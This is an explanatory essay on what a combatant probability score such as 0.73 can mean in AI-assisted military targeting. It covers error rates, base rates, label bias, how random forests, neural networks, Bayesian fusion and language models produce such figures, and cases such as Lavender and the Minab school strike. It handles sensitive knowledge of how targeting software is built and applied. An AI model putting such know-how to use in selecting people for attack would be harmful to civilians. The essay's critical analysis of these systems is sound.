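# Probabilistic confidence scores in military targeting: what a number such as a 0.73 combatant probability can and cannot mean

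## What is a combatant score, and how are its errors counted?

Some armed forces use software that searches surveillance data and assigns numbers to people, vehicles and buildings. A combatant score is a number assigned to a person and presented as the likelihood that he or she belongs to enemy forces or is otherwise a lawful target. "Combatant" here covers members of armed groups as well as the soldiers of a state. The scores exist largely because many fighters in modern wars wear no uniform, so nobody can tell them from civilians on sight. The programs that produce the scores are a type of decision support system, which proposes or ranks targets while a human formally decides.

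In an invented example, an analyst working in the middle of the night has a man's name, his photograph, a map and the figure 0.73 on her screen. The man is in a house at the edge of a town and may soon leave. She has ninety seconds to send the entry to her commander or reject it. The 0.73 does not come from a real system or strike. The example is partly based on a 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, in which a commander receives a recommendation from a partner country's model at 02:47, with "Confidence point nine four". The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer gets thirty of them.

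### Where scores enter targeting

The strike comes late in a long chain of decisions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Military procedures also use a finer sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, where "fix" means determining a location.

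A combatant score usually matters early, while analysts are still building the target list. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates steps that ordinary doctrine tends to combine. The first step, legal qualification, is deciding which class of people the force may lawfully attack, such as all active members of a certain armed group. Wolf sees little sign that states plan to give this decision to software. The second step, classification, is deciding whether a particular person belongs to that class, and the score bears only on this step. The force must then identify and locate the person, for example by establishing that the man in a house is the man on the list. A human approves the target before the strike.

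Soldiers who meet an enemy face to face rarely need both classification and identification. If they may attack any member of a group, they only need to see that the man in front of them is a member. When software scores people from a distance, both steps are necessary, and either can fail while the other succeeds. Wolf cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war as a failure of identification, because the attackers mistook the embassy for another building. People can be misidentified too. Human Rights Watch (2024) warns that residents of a war zone often change numbers and devices, so a phone does not reliably identify its owner. Even if the owner's combatant score is correct, a strike aimed at the phone can hit someone else who is now carrying it.

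The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). If such a weapon misclassifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun describe the harm from a decision support system as indirect, because a human has to accept the false output and act on it. Some systems can work either way. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

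Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only recommends. They think this exclusion rests on a mistake, because the software has already shaped the choice before a human makes it. An analyst who works down a ranked list, for example, did not decide who is on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that commanders may take such output into account, but holds that technical indicators can never replace the legally required human judgement about whether a person is a lawful target.

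### What the public knows about their use

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case, though much of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed officers. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute, describes two systems, the Gospel for fixed targets such as buildings and Lavender for people. According to Human Rights Watch, officers set Lavender's threshold, the minimum score at which a person becomes a proposed target. The Israeli military has acknowledged only a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources".

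Some firmer evidence comes from a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a closely related tool, but it knows less about the Gospel.

There is less evidence of the United States scoring people, apart from leaked slides about SKYNET, an older intelligence programme that scored phone users in Pakistan. American and NATO forces now use the Maven Smart System, a decision support system built largely by Palantir. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, from March 2026, reports commanders saying that Maven and similar tools attach a confidence level to each target, depending on the underlying data. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the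 British defence institute RUSI, lists classifying "objects and people of interest" among the tasks of Maven's tools. Neither account establishes that Maven gives individuals a combatant score, since a confidence level could equally apply to a missile launcher.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran, as promising in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That promise does not cover how much checking precedes those decisions, and RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. To judge a score, an outsider would need details such as the input data, the threshold in force on a given day and the test results, which mostly remain secret.

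### Rankings, similarity scores and probabilities

Published descriptions of Lavender disagree on what its score means. Fortune (2024) describes a similarity score from one to 100, given to almost everyone in Gaza "based on how many characteristics they matched" with known militants. The NZ Herald describes the predicted probability, as a percentage, that a person is a militant. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, in a passage that Wolf quotes, says the machine both rates people by likelihood and ranks them.

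Rankings, similarity scores and probabilities are different quantities. A ranking gives only an order. The person in tenth place is rated more suspicious than the person in eleventh, but all of the first hundred could be civilians. A similarity score measures resemblance to known examples. A probability is a claim about how often something is true, and anyone with the right records could test it. If the scores are calibrated, about 73 per cent of the people scored 0.73 are combatants.

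Suppose a system checks 100 characteristics, and 400 people in a city match exactly 73 of them. Each of the 400 has a similarity score of 0.73, but only 40 of them, or 10 per cent, are combatants. One of the 400 might also stand 1,500th in a ranking of 100,000 residents. All three numbers can be right at once, so an analyst who sees only "0.73" on a screen has to guess whether it is a similarity score, a probability or a ranking.

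Counting matches also hides which characteristics matched. Wolf imagines a list of ten features where a person who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the enemy group. With nine of the ten, the probability might be 80 per cent for one combination and 75 for another. A feature can also lower the probability. In Wolf's example, being female reduces it from 90 per cent to 0.1. Even Wolf's careful article treats Lavender's rating in one place as a probability and in another as a measure of how many of the features a person shows.

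Civilian software also makes it easy to treat a confidence score as a rate of correct identifications. IBM's *Confidence score*, a help page for image-inspection software, defines a score of 0.75 as meaning that the model "has a confidence of 75%" in its identification. Most readers will take this to mean that three in four such identifications are correct. That may be true, but only a count of past cases could establish it, and the definition does not mention one.

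Applying a threshold then hides any remaining doubt. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature released in July 2026 by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, illustrates this with a fictional story, although its makers say armies already use the technology it shows. An army gives the residents of a town a risk score from 1 to 10 for their "likelihood" of belonging to the opposing force, and the software classes everyone who scores seven or above as a member. A 30-year-old man named Christo scores seven. About 20 per cent of his Instagram followers and 30 per cent of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has called members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him passing a major base three times. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms his classification.

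Nothing in the story supports reading Christo's seven as a 70 per cent probability, and a scale from 1 to 10 could as easily be a tally of warning signs. The cut-off also puts him in the same class as a man who scored ten.

### Counting the errors

Once a threshold is set, every person is either flagged or not flagged. The ground truth is whether that person is in fact a combatant, regardless of what the score or an intelligence file indicates. Combining the two gives four outcomes, and all the usual error measures are fractions calculated from their counts.

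In an invented population of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are combatants, so the base rate, the share of combatants in the population, is 2 per cent. A system scores everyone and flags 1,400 of the combatants and 980 civilians.

| Invented population | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Civilians | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,380 | 97,620 | 100,000 |

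| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all people whom the system classes correctly | (1,400 + 97,020) ÷ 100,000 | 98.4 per cent |
| False positive rate: share of all civilians whom it wrongly flags | 980 ÷ 98,000 | 1 per cent |
| Miss rate: share of all combatants whom it fails to flag | 600 ÷ 2,000 | 30 per cent |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged people who are civilians | 980 ÷ 2,380 | 41 per cent |
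| Precision: share of flagged people who are combatants | 1,400 ÷ 2,380 | 59 per cent |

All of these figures describe the same system on the same day. A spokesman and a critic could both be right if the first said that it is more than 98 per cent accurate and the second replied that four in ten of its proposed targets are civilians.

Accuracy is the least useful of the measures here because it comes mostly from the 97,020 civilians whom the system correctly did not flag. A program that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate even though it would miss every combatant.

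The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easier to mix up, since both count the same 980 civilians. The false positive rate divides them by all civilians in the population, so a civilian about whom nothing else is known has a 1 in 100 risk of being flagged. The false discovery rate divides them by the 2,380 people on the list, of whom 41 in every 100 are civilians. This second rate is the one that matters for deciding about a strike, because the analyst sees only the people on the list and not the 97,620 whom the system passed over.

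Legal writing does not always distinguish the false positive rate from the false discovery rate. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which members of the non-target class are classed as targets, which appears to be the false positive rate. But in Wolf's worked example, people who show all the features are targets with 99 per cent probability, and the rate of false positives is 1 in 100. That is a share of the people flagged, so it is a false discovery rate. In the invented population the two rates differ by a factor of 41, so a commander promised "one per cent false positives" would need to ask whether that means one per cent of non-targets or one per cent of the people flagged.

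The gap depends on the base rate. In the next table, the false positive rate stays at 1 per cent and the miss rate at 30 per cent, and only the number of combatants among the 100,000 adults changes. These figures are also invented.

| Combatants | Base rate | Flagged combatants | Flagged civilians | False discovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 per cent | 14,000 | 800 | 5 per cent | 93.2 per cent |
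| 2,000 | 2 per cent | 1,400 | 980 | 41 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| 200 | 0.2 per cent | 140 | 998 | 88 per cent | 98.9 per cent |

As combatants become rarer, accuracy rises, but so does the share of civilians among the people flagged. If a force tested its software on a sample where one person in five was a combatant, then used it in a city where one in 500 was, the false discovery rate would rise from 5 per cent to 88 per cent, even if the software performed exactly as well on combatants and on civilians as before.

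Human review can lower the proportion of civilians among the people flagged. Wolf uses the term "detection rate" for the share of wrongly flagged civilians whom the operator catches. If reviewers in the 2,000-combatant population caught half of the 980 civilians and wrongly cleared no combatants, 490 of the 1,890 people still flagged would be civilians, or 26 per cent. If reviewers approved every flag, the proportion would stay at 41 per cent.

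None of these fractions measures how many people are killed. The force may never find some of the people it has flagged, and a strike on a correctly flagged man may kill his family. The facts can also change between the flag and the strike. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, the team would review its information and often find that Hamas had left the building and families had since moved in.

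## How does a system arrive at a number such as 0.73?

Software that scores people usually learns from examples. Its developers gather data on people whom someone has already labeled as combatants or civilians, and a training program searches that data for patterns that separate the two groups. The finished model applies those patterns to other people. The labels therefore determine what the score measures, and in war few of them have been checked against ground truth.

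### Who labels the examples

Labels for combatants come from intelligence work. Yee (2025), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, describes how American officials prepared drone strikes in Somalia and Yemen between 2011 and 2013. A military task force worked with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to assemble a "baseball card" on each potential target from phone calls, text messages, emails and captured computer drives. Such a file records what analysts concluded about a man. Yee, a philosopher of science, quotes a survey of military intelligence according to which "most substantive intelligence is not fact but expert judgment made under uncertainty". A label leaves out that uncertainty, so a man whom three sources place in a militia camp and a man whom one neighbour accused can both enter the training data as "combatant".

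Labels also reflect the assumptions of the people who assign them. According to a book by Sarah Shoker that Yee cites, before 2012 the Obama administration routinely left men and boys of military age out of its counts of civilians killed by drones, in effect counting them as combatants. A system trained on strike records like these would treat being male and of military age as evidence that someone is a combatant, and every man killed by mistake would count as a correct example. In a hypothetical case, 73 of 100 people with a certain pattern of behaviour are labelled "combatant", but 15 of those labels are wrong. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly would give the pattern a score of 0.73, although only 58 of the 100 people are combatants.

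Labels for civilians are scarcer than labels for fighters, because an army has good reason to keep a list of suspected fighters but little reason to investigate people just to confirm that they are civilians. Developers can make up for the shortage by treating everyone without a label as a civilian. Something close to this seems to have happened in Pakistan, where the NSA collected the metadata of more than 55 million phones (records of who called whom, when and where). In an account that Yee quotes, the algorithm received the metadata of "a small number of 'known terrorists'" and searched the rest for similar patterns. Lavender was also reportedly trained on the data of known operatives.

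Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled examples. Some of the supposed civilians are combatants whom the army has not found, so the model estimates the chance that a person is already on the army's list rather than the chance that the person is a combatant. In the invented population of 100,000 adults with 2,000 combatants, suppose that the army has identified 400 of the combatants, or a fifth. Suppose also that 73 per cent of the people who share a certain pattern of behaviour are combatants, and that a fifth of those combatants are on the list. A model trained on the whole population would then give the pattern a score of about 0.15. Developers who know the fraction of combatants on the list can divide the score by it to recover 0.73.

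The correction requires a good estimate of the total number of combatants and a list of known combatants that fairly represents them all. Armies seldom have either, and their lists tend to over-represent the fighters who are easiest to find. If the 400 known combatants are mostly men who talk carelessly on the phone, the model will give high scores to others who do the same, and no single correction factor will fix the scores of more disciplined combatants.

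### What the system can observe

The data on each person consists of features, such as the number of phones he has used in a year or the places he visits. Wolf divides features into two types according to their connection with the law. If a force may attack certain people because they transport munitions for an armed group, software that classified a man by detecting him doing so would be using a legally determinative feature, because the same fact would put him on the list and make him a lawful target. The software could still err, for instance by mistaking crates of vegetables for shells.

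A proxy feature has no legal weight itself but tends to occur together with the fact that does. Wolf's standard example is the uniform. The law permits an attack on an enemy soldier because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, whatever he is wearing. Uniforms are still an excellent proxy in wars between states, because armies make their own soldiers wear them and stop other people from doing so. A commander can therefore ignore the small chance that a man in uniform is not a soldier.

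Many armed groups deliberately avoid displaying such a marker. Developers can instead combine many weak proxies into what Wolf calls a composite proxy feature. As an illustration, Wolf cites media reports about Israel's methods, without vouching for them. The reports mention belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. None of these makes anyone a lawful target. They support an inference, which is weaker the more civilians do the same things.

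War can change how strongly a habit indicates that someone is a combatant. In a hypothetical city at peace, 30 per cent of combatants and 3 per cent of civilians change phones often, so the habit is ten times as common among combatants. When bombing begins, families flee, lose their phones and borrow others, and the shares rise to 45 per cent of combatants and 30 per cent of civilians. The habit is now only one and a half times as common among combatants, but a model trained on the peacetime data still treats it as strong evidence.

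Contacts and travel raise a similar problem. A militant's brother, doctor and landlord all have his phone number, and a taxi driver may pass the same base every day. Contacts also make one person's score depend on another's. If an analyst wrongly labels a shopkeeper as a combatant, everyone who rings him about an order has a call to a "known militant" on record.

Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often a given combination of proxies picks out the wrong people. A force needs that error rate to judge whether a better combination is worth the delay and computing time. Halving the errors spares many more people when 20 in 100 proposed targets are civilians than when one in 100 is. This measurement, too, requires people whose true status is known.

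### Whether "terrorist" is a category that software can learn

Yee has a more basic objection, which would apply even if every analyst worked with perfect care. Terrorism is a construct, a concept like intelligence or well-being that researchers must infer because they cannot observe it directly. Yee argues that machine-learning models of terrorism fail three tests that philosophers of science apply to constructs.

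Construct legitimacy concerns whether a concept is sound enough to measure. A review of more than 100 definitions of terrorism found that they shared at most one element, the production of violence. American authorities have arrested people as terrorists for intending to give medical aid to al-Qaeda members, and a 2014 Saudi law classed calls for atheist thought as terrorism. Yee contrasts terrorism with height, which anyone can check with a tape measure. Two observers can agree on every physical fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it was terrorism, because the word also expresses a judgement about legitimacy. A model learns that judgement from the labels people give its training data.

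Criterion validity is agreement with other measures that researchers already accept. On this point, Yee compares one study that reported 95 per cent accuracy with another that had a false positive rate of up to 21 per cent, both using similar satellite data. The comparison is weak, because the first figure was for predicting the type of weapon in an attack and the second came from a model of where attacks happen. Yee's more telling figure is that nearly half of the attacks listed for 2002 to 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, a widely used public record, have no known perpetrator. A model trained on this database can learn only about the kinds of attacker who have been identified.

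A measure has construct validity, the test in Yee's title, if it tracks the intended concept and continues to do so over time. During the French Revolution, "terrorism" referred to violence by the state. A model trained on labels from that period would miss a modern bomber unaffiliated with any government. Yee thinks meanings can also change over short periods, and that the change is hard to notice because a wrong prediction may be due to a bad model or to a change in the concept.

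Yee concludes that armies should at most use such software to find specific people they already know about. People could judge Osama bin Laden to be a terrorist without a general theory of terrorism, and a program can recognise his face without one. Of Wolf's stages, Yee would allow software to identify and locate a person but not to classify one. Even the permitted use is unreliable. Nexus 7, which the American military used to track known individuals and groups in Iraq and Afghanistan, was at best 70 per cent accurate.

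How much of this applies to a combatant score depends on the label. "Member of the military wing of Hamas" is a much narrower category than "terrorist". An armed group has commanders and a payroll, so membership is partly a fact about the group and does not depend on an outsider's judgment of its cause. That answers much of the objection about legitimacy, and Yee accepts that narrow uses of the concept can be sound. But somebody still has to decide whether to count the group's cook, the policeman on its payroll and the man who quit two years ago. A different decision produces different training data and changes what a score of 0.73 means. Biased labels and shifting meanings remain a problem for both categories.

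### 73 trees out of 100

A random forest is one of the simpler ways to calculate a score from labels and features. It consists of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether a person has used more than three phones this year and, if so, whether he has called a number on a watch list. Each path through the questions ends at a small group of training examples with the same answers. If most of that group are labelled "combatant", the tree outputs "combatant".

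A single decision tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, so the training program builds many trees, say 100. It builds each one from a different random sample of the examples and makes only a random selection of features available at each question. The system then runs a new person's data through every tree. If 73 trees output "combatant" and 27 output "civilian", the score is 0.73.

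So the figure measures how stable the result is when the program varies the examples and features each tree uses. The 100 trees are not independent, because they all learn from the same labels, and a mistake repeated throughout the labels will affect most of them.

Counting votes also discards how close each vote was. A tree outputs "combatant" whether 51 or 99 of the 100 examples at the end of the path carry that label. Some programs avoid this by averaging the share of examples labelled "combatant" across the trees. Suppose that in each of 100 trees, a man is placed in a group where 73 per cent of the examples are labelled "combatant". Averaging gives him a score of 0.73, while counting votes gives him 1.00 because every tree outputs "combatant". Both scores come from the same evidence and differ only because of a software setting.

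### A gap of 0.995

A neural network multiplies the features by adjustable weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. At the end of a simple two-category network stand two raw outputs, one for "combatant" and one for "civilian". They can be any numbers, including negative ones. The softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to one. If *a* is the raw output for "combatant" and *b* the raw output for "civilian", then

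score = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ), where e is about 2.718.

If the two outputs were 2.195 and 1.200, their exponentials would be about 8.98 and 3.32, and dividing 8.98 by their sum, 12.30, would give 0.73. Outputs of 10.995 and 10 would give the same score, because the score depends only on the gap between the outputs, which is 0.995 in both cases. A gap of zero gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

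This formula would turn any two numbers into shares of 100 per cent, including the outputs for a record with half its fields empty or an unrelated photograph, so it does not by itself make the result a frequency. The link with frequencies comes from training. For each example, the training program calculates a penalty, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the share given to the correct label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. An output of 0.73 for "combatant" incurs a penalty of 0.31 if the example's label is "combatant" and 1.31 if it is "civilian". Over many examples with the same features, the average penalty is lowest when the output equals the proportion of them labelled "combatant".

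If 73 per cent of people with certain characteristics were labelled combatants in the training data, an ideally trained network would output 0.73 for a new person with those characteristics. Real networks often give scores closer to 0 or 1, though engineers can correct this overconfidence after training. Neither training nor this adjustment corrects any wrong labels in the data.

### Two reports and a 2 per cent prior

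Bayesian fusion takes an initial probability, the prior, and updates it with each piece of evidence, instead of learning a pattern from labelled people. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often it turns up for combatants as for civilians.

The prior is the invented population's base rate of 2 per cent. An informant names 50 per cent of combatants and 5 per cent of civilians as members of the armed group, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. A partner country's intelligence agency names 53 per cent of combatants and 4 per cent of civilians, which gives a ratio of 13.25. One man appears in both reports.

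| Invented population | Combatants | Civilians | Share who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2 per cent |
| Named by the informant | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17 per cent |
| Named by the informant and the agency | 530 | 196 | 73 per cent |

The usual calculation reaches the same result faster by using odds. A probability of 2 per cent means odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying 1/49 by 10 and then by 13.25 gives odds of about 2.70 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73.

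The multiplication is valid only if, among combatants, the agency is no more likely to name people the informant named than people the informant did not name, and the same holds among civilians. Suppose the agency copied the informant's list. Then all 5,900 people the informant named also appear in the agency's report, and the share of combatants among them stays at 17 per cent. The correct likelihood ratio for the copied report is therefore 1. Software that does not account for the copying will still multiply the odds by 13.25, and the analyst will see two sources and a score of 0.73.

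Partial copying is harder to detect. If the agency did some work of its own but relied mainly on the informant, its report might have a ratio of 2, making the probability 29 per cent. The prior matters as much as the reports do. The same two independent reports would give 97 per cent in a district where one adult in five is a combatant, and 21 per cent where one in 500 is.

A reviewer can see this method's assumptions, unlike the neural network's, and can ask where the 2 per cent came from or how the agency got its names. The answers may still be guesses, because estimating a likelihood ratio requires counting how often such reports name civilians, which again requires knowing who was a civilian.

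### Evidence that supports neither side

Combat identification is the military task of sorting whatever a force detects into friend, enemy or neutral. Some methods use the theory of belief functions, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief functions are useful when evidence doesn't distinguish between categories. For example, camera footage of a man with a rifle may not show whether he is a fighter or a shopkeeper guarding his stock. A belief function can assign weight to "combatant or civilian" as a single option, whereas ordinary probability has to divide it between the two.

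In an invented example, the combined evidence places a weight of 0.56 on "combatant", 0.10 on "civilian" and 0.34 on "one or the other". The support for "combatant" is at least 0.56, and would be 0.90 if all the undecided weight turned out to belong there. A commander who wants one number needs a rule for converting this range, and several such rules exist.

| Conversion rule | Calculation | Probability of "combatant" |
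|---|---|---|
| Split the undecided weight equally | 0.56 + 0.34 ÷ 2 | 0.73 |
| Compare the highest possible support for each side | 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.44) | 0.67 |
| Leave out the undecided weight | 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.10) | 0.85 |
| Split the undecided weight by a base rate of 2 per cent | 0.56 + 0.34 × 0.02 | 0.57 |

Equal splitting is the best-known rule. The theorist Philippe Smets called it the pignistic transformation, from the Latin for a wager, because it yields the odds at which a person holding these beliefs should bet. Its drawback is that the result depends on which categories the designers include. If they add "friendly" as a third possibility and the undecided weight of 0.34 covers all three, "combatant" receives a third of that weight instead of half, and its probability drops from 0.73 to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.70, that change alone would take the man off the list.

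A supporter of belief functions can reply that the theory is most useful before its range is converted to a single number. An operator who saw "0.56 to 0.90" on a screen could tell that a third of the evidence does not favor either classification, which 0.73 alone does not show. That benefit is lost if the rest of the targeting process accepts only single numbers.

### A confidence that a language model states

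A language model can also produce the number, without a dedicated scoring step. An analyst can give the model an intelligence file and ask whether the man in it is a combatant and how certain that answer is. The reply may be "fairly likely", or it may be "0.73". The model generates the figure as it generates any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The figure need not come from a count of trees or a product of likelihood ratios. The commander in The Cove's scenario could not tell what kind of calculation, if any, produced the 0.94.

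The same model can produce other numbers for the same question. Its final step is a softmax, which assigns a probability to each possible next word, so an engineer can read off the share that goes to "yes" rather than "no". An analyst can also ask the question 100 times, with some randomness in the replies, and count the "yes" answers. A screen could show any of these numbers as "confidence", although in a hypothetical case the stated confidence might be 0.90, the share for "yes" 0.97 and the count 73 out of 100.

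Stated confidence can still be informative. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) used six sets of questions to compare six models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer with counterparts that do not. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's stated confidence better matched how often it was right.

Training can also aim at this agreement directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer regardless of how sure the model was, so it does not penalise a wrong guess more for being confident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With a stated confidence of 0.73, the reward is about 0.93 for a correct answer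 and about −0.53 for a wrong one. A model that gets 73 per cent of a certain kind of question right receives the highest average reward by stating 0.73. This method improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary training made calibration worse.

These results come from questions with known answers. To train a model in the same way on intelligence files, developers would have to decide which of its verdicts were correct, so they would face the same problem with labels again. Confidence expressed in words is also hard to convert into a number. Yee cites research by Irwin and Mandel in which about a quarter of experts were inconsistent when they translated terms such as "likely" into numbers, so a model's "fairly likely" may become 0.6 in one office and 0.8 in another.

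### Faults that the score does not register

All of these methods take the input data as given. A random forest does not account for the possibility that the phone belongs to someone else unless its developers designed it to. Yee quotes a former participant in the American drone programme, who said that analysts attributed phones or other identifiers to the wrong person in a "stunning" number of cases. Sometimes they realised only months or years later that "it was his mother's phone the whole time".

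Anyone who knows how often such errors happen can easily estimate their effect. Suppose a phone's record justifies a score of 0.73 for its registered owner, but in one case in five someone else now carries the phone, and that person has only the average probability of being a combatant, 0.02. The probability that the person holding the phone is a combatant is then 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.59. The system will still show 0.73 because it has no variable for whether the phone has changed hands. These figures are invented, and an army would find it hard to measure how often phones change hands.

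Translation errors enter earlier, when software turns intercepted speech into text. In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a translation program had once picked the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The people checking the translation missed the error at first. A program that later scored the transcript would classify the conversation as being about weapons, possibly with high confidence, because the English text is clear.

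Records also go out of date. In the worst reported case, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. The mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

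The fullest account of the cause comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an internal Pentagon investigation. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The school stood on land that had once belonged to the military compound, but satellite images had for years shown walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some intelligence analysts noticed this, but their findings never reached the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. CNN had reported in July that military personnel ignored warnings about old entries in the database (Sgourdou, 2026, for HuffPost Greece).

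Public sources would have been enough for a check. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school had a website and had been visible online for years. The correct information was also available to some of the analysts, but it was missing from the one record on which the target list depended.

Software played a part in what followed, but how large a part is unsettled. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Maven Smart System included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that took hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess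 the site. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the investigation.

No confidence score is known to have been involved in the Minab case. Chennamkulath and EconoTimes describe a wrong classification and a recommendation but mention no number. The Economist reports that Maven attaches confidence levels to targets, but not whether the school had one. If it did, a database that listed the school as a military facility would have given the scoring program no basis for lowering the score. Minab is therefore evidence about bad records and hurried checking, but it cannot show whether Maven's confidence levels are well calibrated.

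The investigation might settle the matter. Senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

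## Can one person have a 73 per cent chance of being a combatant?

A probability is always the probability of some event, but a screen that shows "combatant: 0.73" does not show which event. The figure could be the probability that the man resembles known members of an armed group, that he is a member, that the force may lawfully attack him now, or that he is the person at the aim point, where the weapon will land.

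One of these claims can be true while another is false. A taxi driver who passes a base every day may resemble known members without being one. A member who has surrendered or is unconscious is still a member, but the law forbids attacking him. A man the force could lawfully attack may be forty kilometres from the house it is about to bomb.

A commander needs to know that the attack is lawful and that the right man is in the house. The training data mostly concern whether a person resembles known combatants and whether he belongs to an armed group. Even if both questions are answered correctly, the attackers can still misidentify the target, as happened in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

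### Ninety per cent, three times over

In a hypothetical case, a strike goes as intended only if three things are true: the phone records belong to the right man, the software classifies him correctly, and the man in the house is the man on the list. Each step is right 90 per cent of the time, and errors at the three steps are independent. The chance that all three are right is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73 per cent. Three officers could each truthfully report 90 per cent confidence in their own step, yet more than one strike in four would involve a mistake.

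A score of 0.73 might describe that whole chain or only the classification. If it describes only the classification, and each of the other two steps is right 90 per cent of the time, all three steps are right in 0.73 × 0.9 × 0.9 of cases, or 59 per cent.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, which they may not be. A phone that has changed hands, for example, can make both the records and the location misleading. The whole chain is right 90 per cent of the time if all three 90 per cent steps fail on the same cases, but only 70 per cent of the time if no two of them fail on the same case.

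A longer chain of classifications is much more likely to contain an error. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a visual inspection system that classifies 95 per cent of images correctly. Inspecting a large item can take 30 images, and the chance of at least one error among them is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. The same calculation would apply to software that had to recognise one car in 30 successive camera views.

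### A card lying face down

Suppose that the event is now clear: the man is a member of the armed group today. He either is or is not, so it is not obvious what a number between 0 and 1 could describe. In May 2011, three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama said of bin Laden's presence in the house that "this was still a 55/45 situation". The statistician Philip Dawid uses the remark as an example in *On Individual Risk* (2014), a survey of what a probability about one person or event might mean. He sorts theories by whether they attach probability to groups or to individuals.

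For frequentists, a probability is a proportion in a series of cases, such as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses or the share of combatants among people with a certain phone record. The 0.73 therefore describes the group. One man's status is already a fact, so the only possible proportions for him are 0 and 1. Frequentists see this as a strength of their view, because anyone with the records can check a group's proportion, but nobody can check a 0.73 probability for one man. They would apply the group's figure to a new case only if it repeated the same trial under identical conditions, and people are rarely alike in every relevant respect.

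Dawid discusses a card game in which a player wins unless the dealt card is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75 per cent. Over 10,000 deals, the usual margin of error gives a range of 74 to 76 per cent. Three researchers who study violence risk applied the same formula to a single deal and got a range of 12 to 99 per cent. Dawid objects that the success rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100 per cent, so the range describes nothing. Similarly, "0.73, plus or minus 0.10" can express doubt about the share of combatants in a group, but it cannot mean that one man is somewhere between 63 and 83 per cent combatant.

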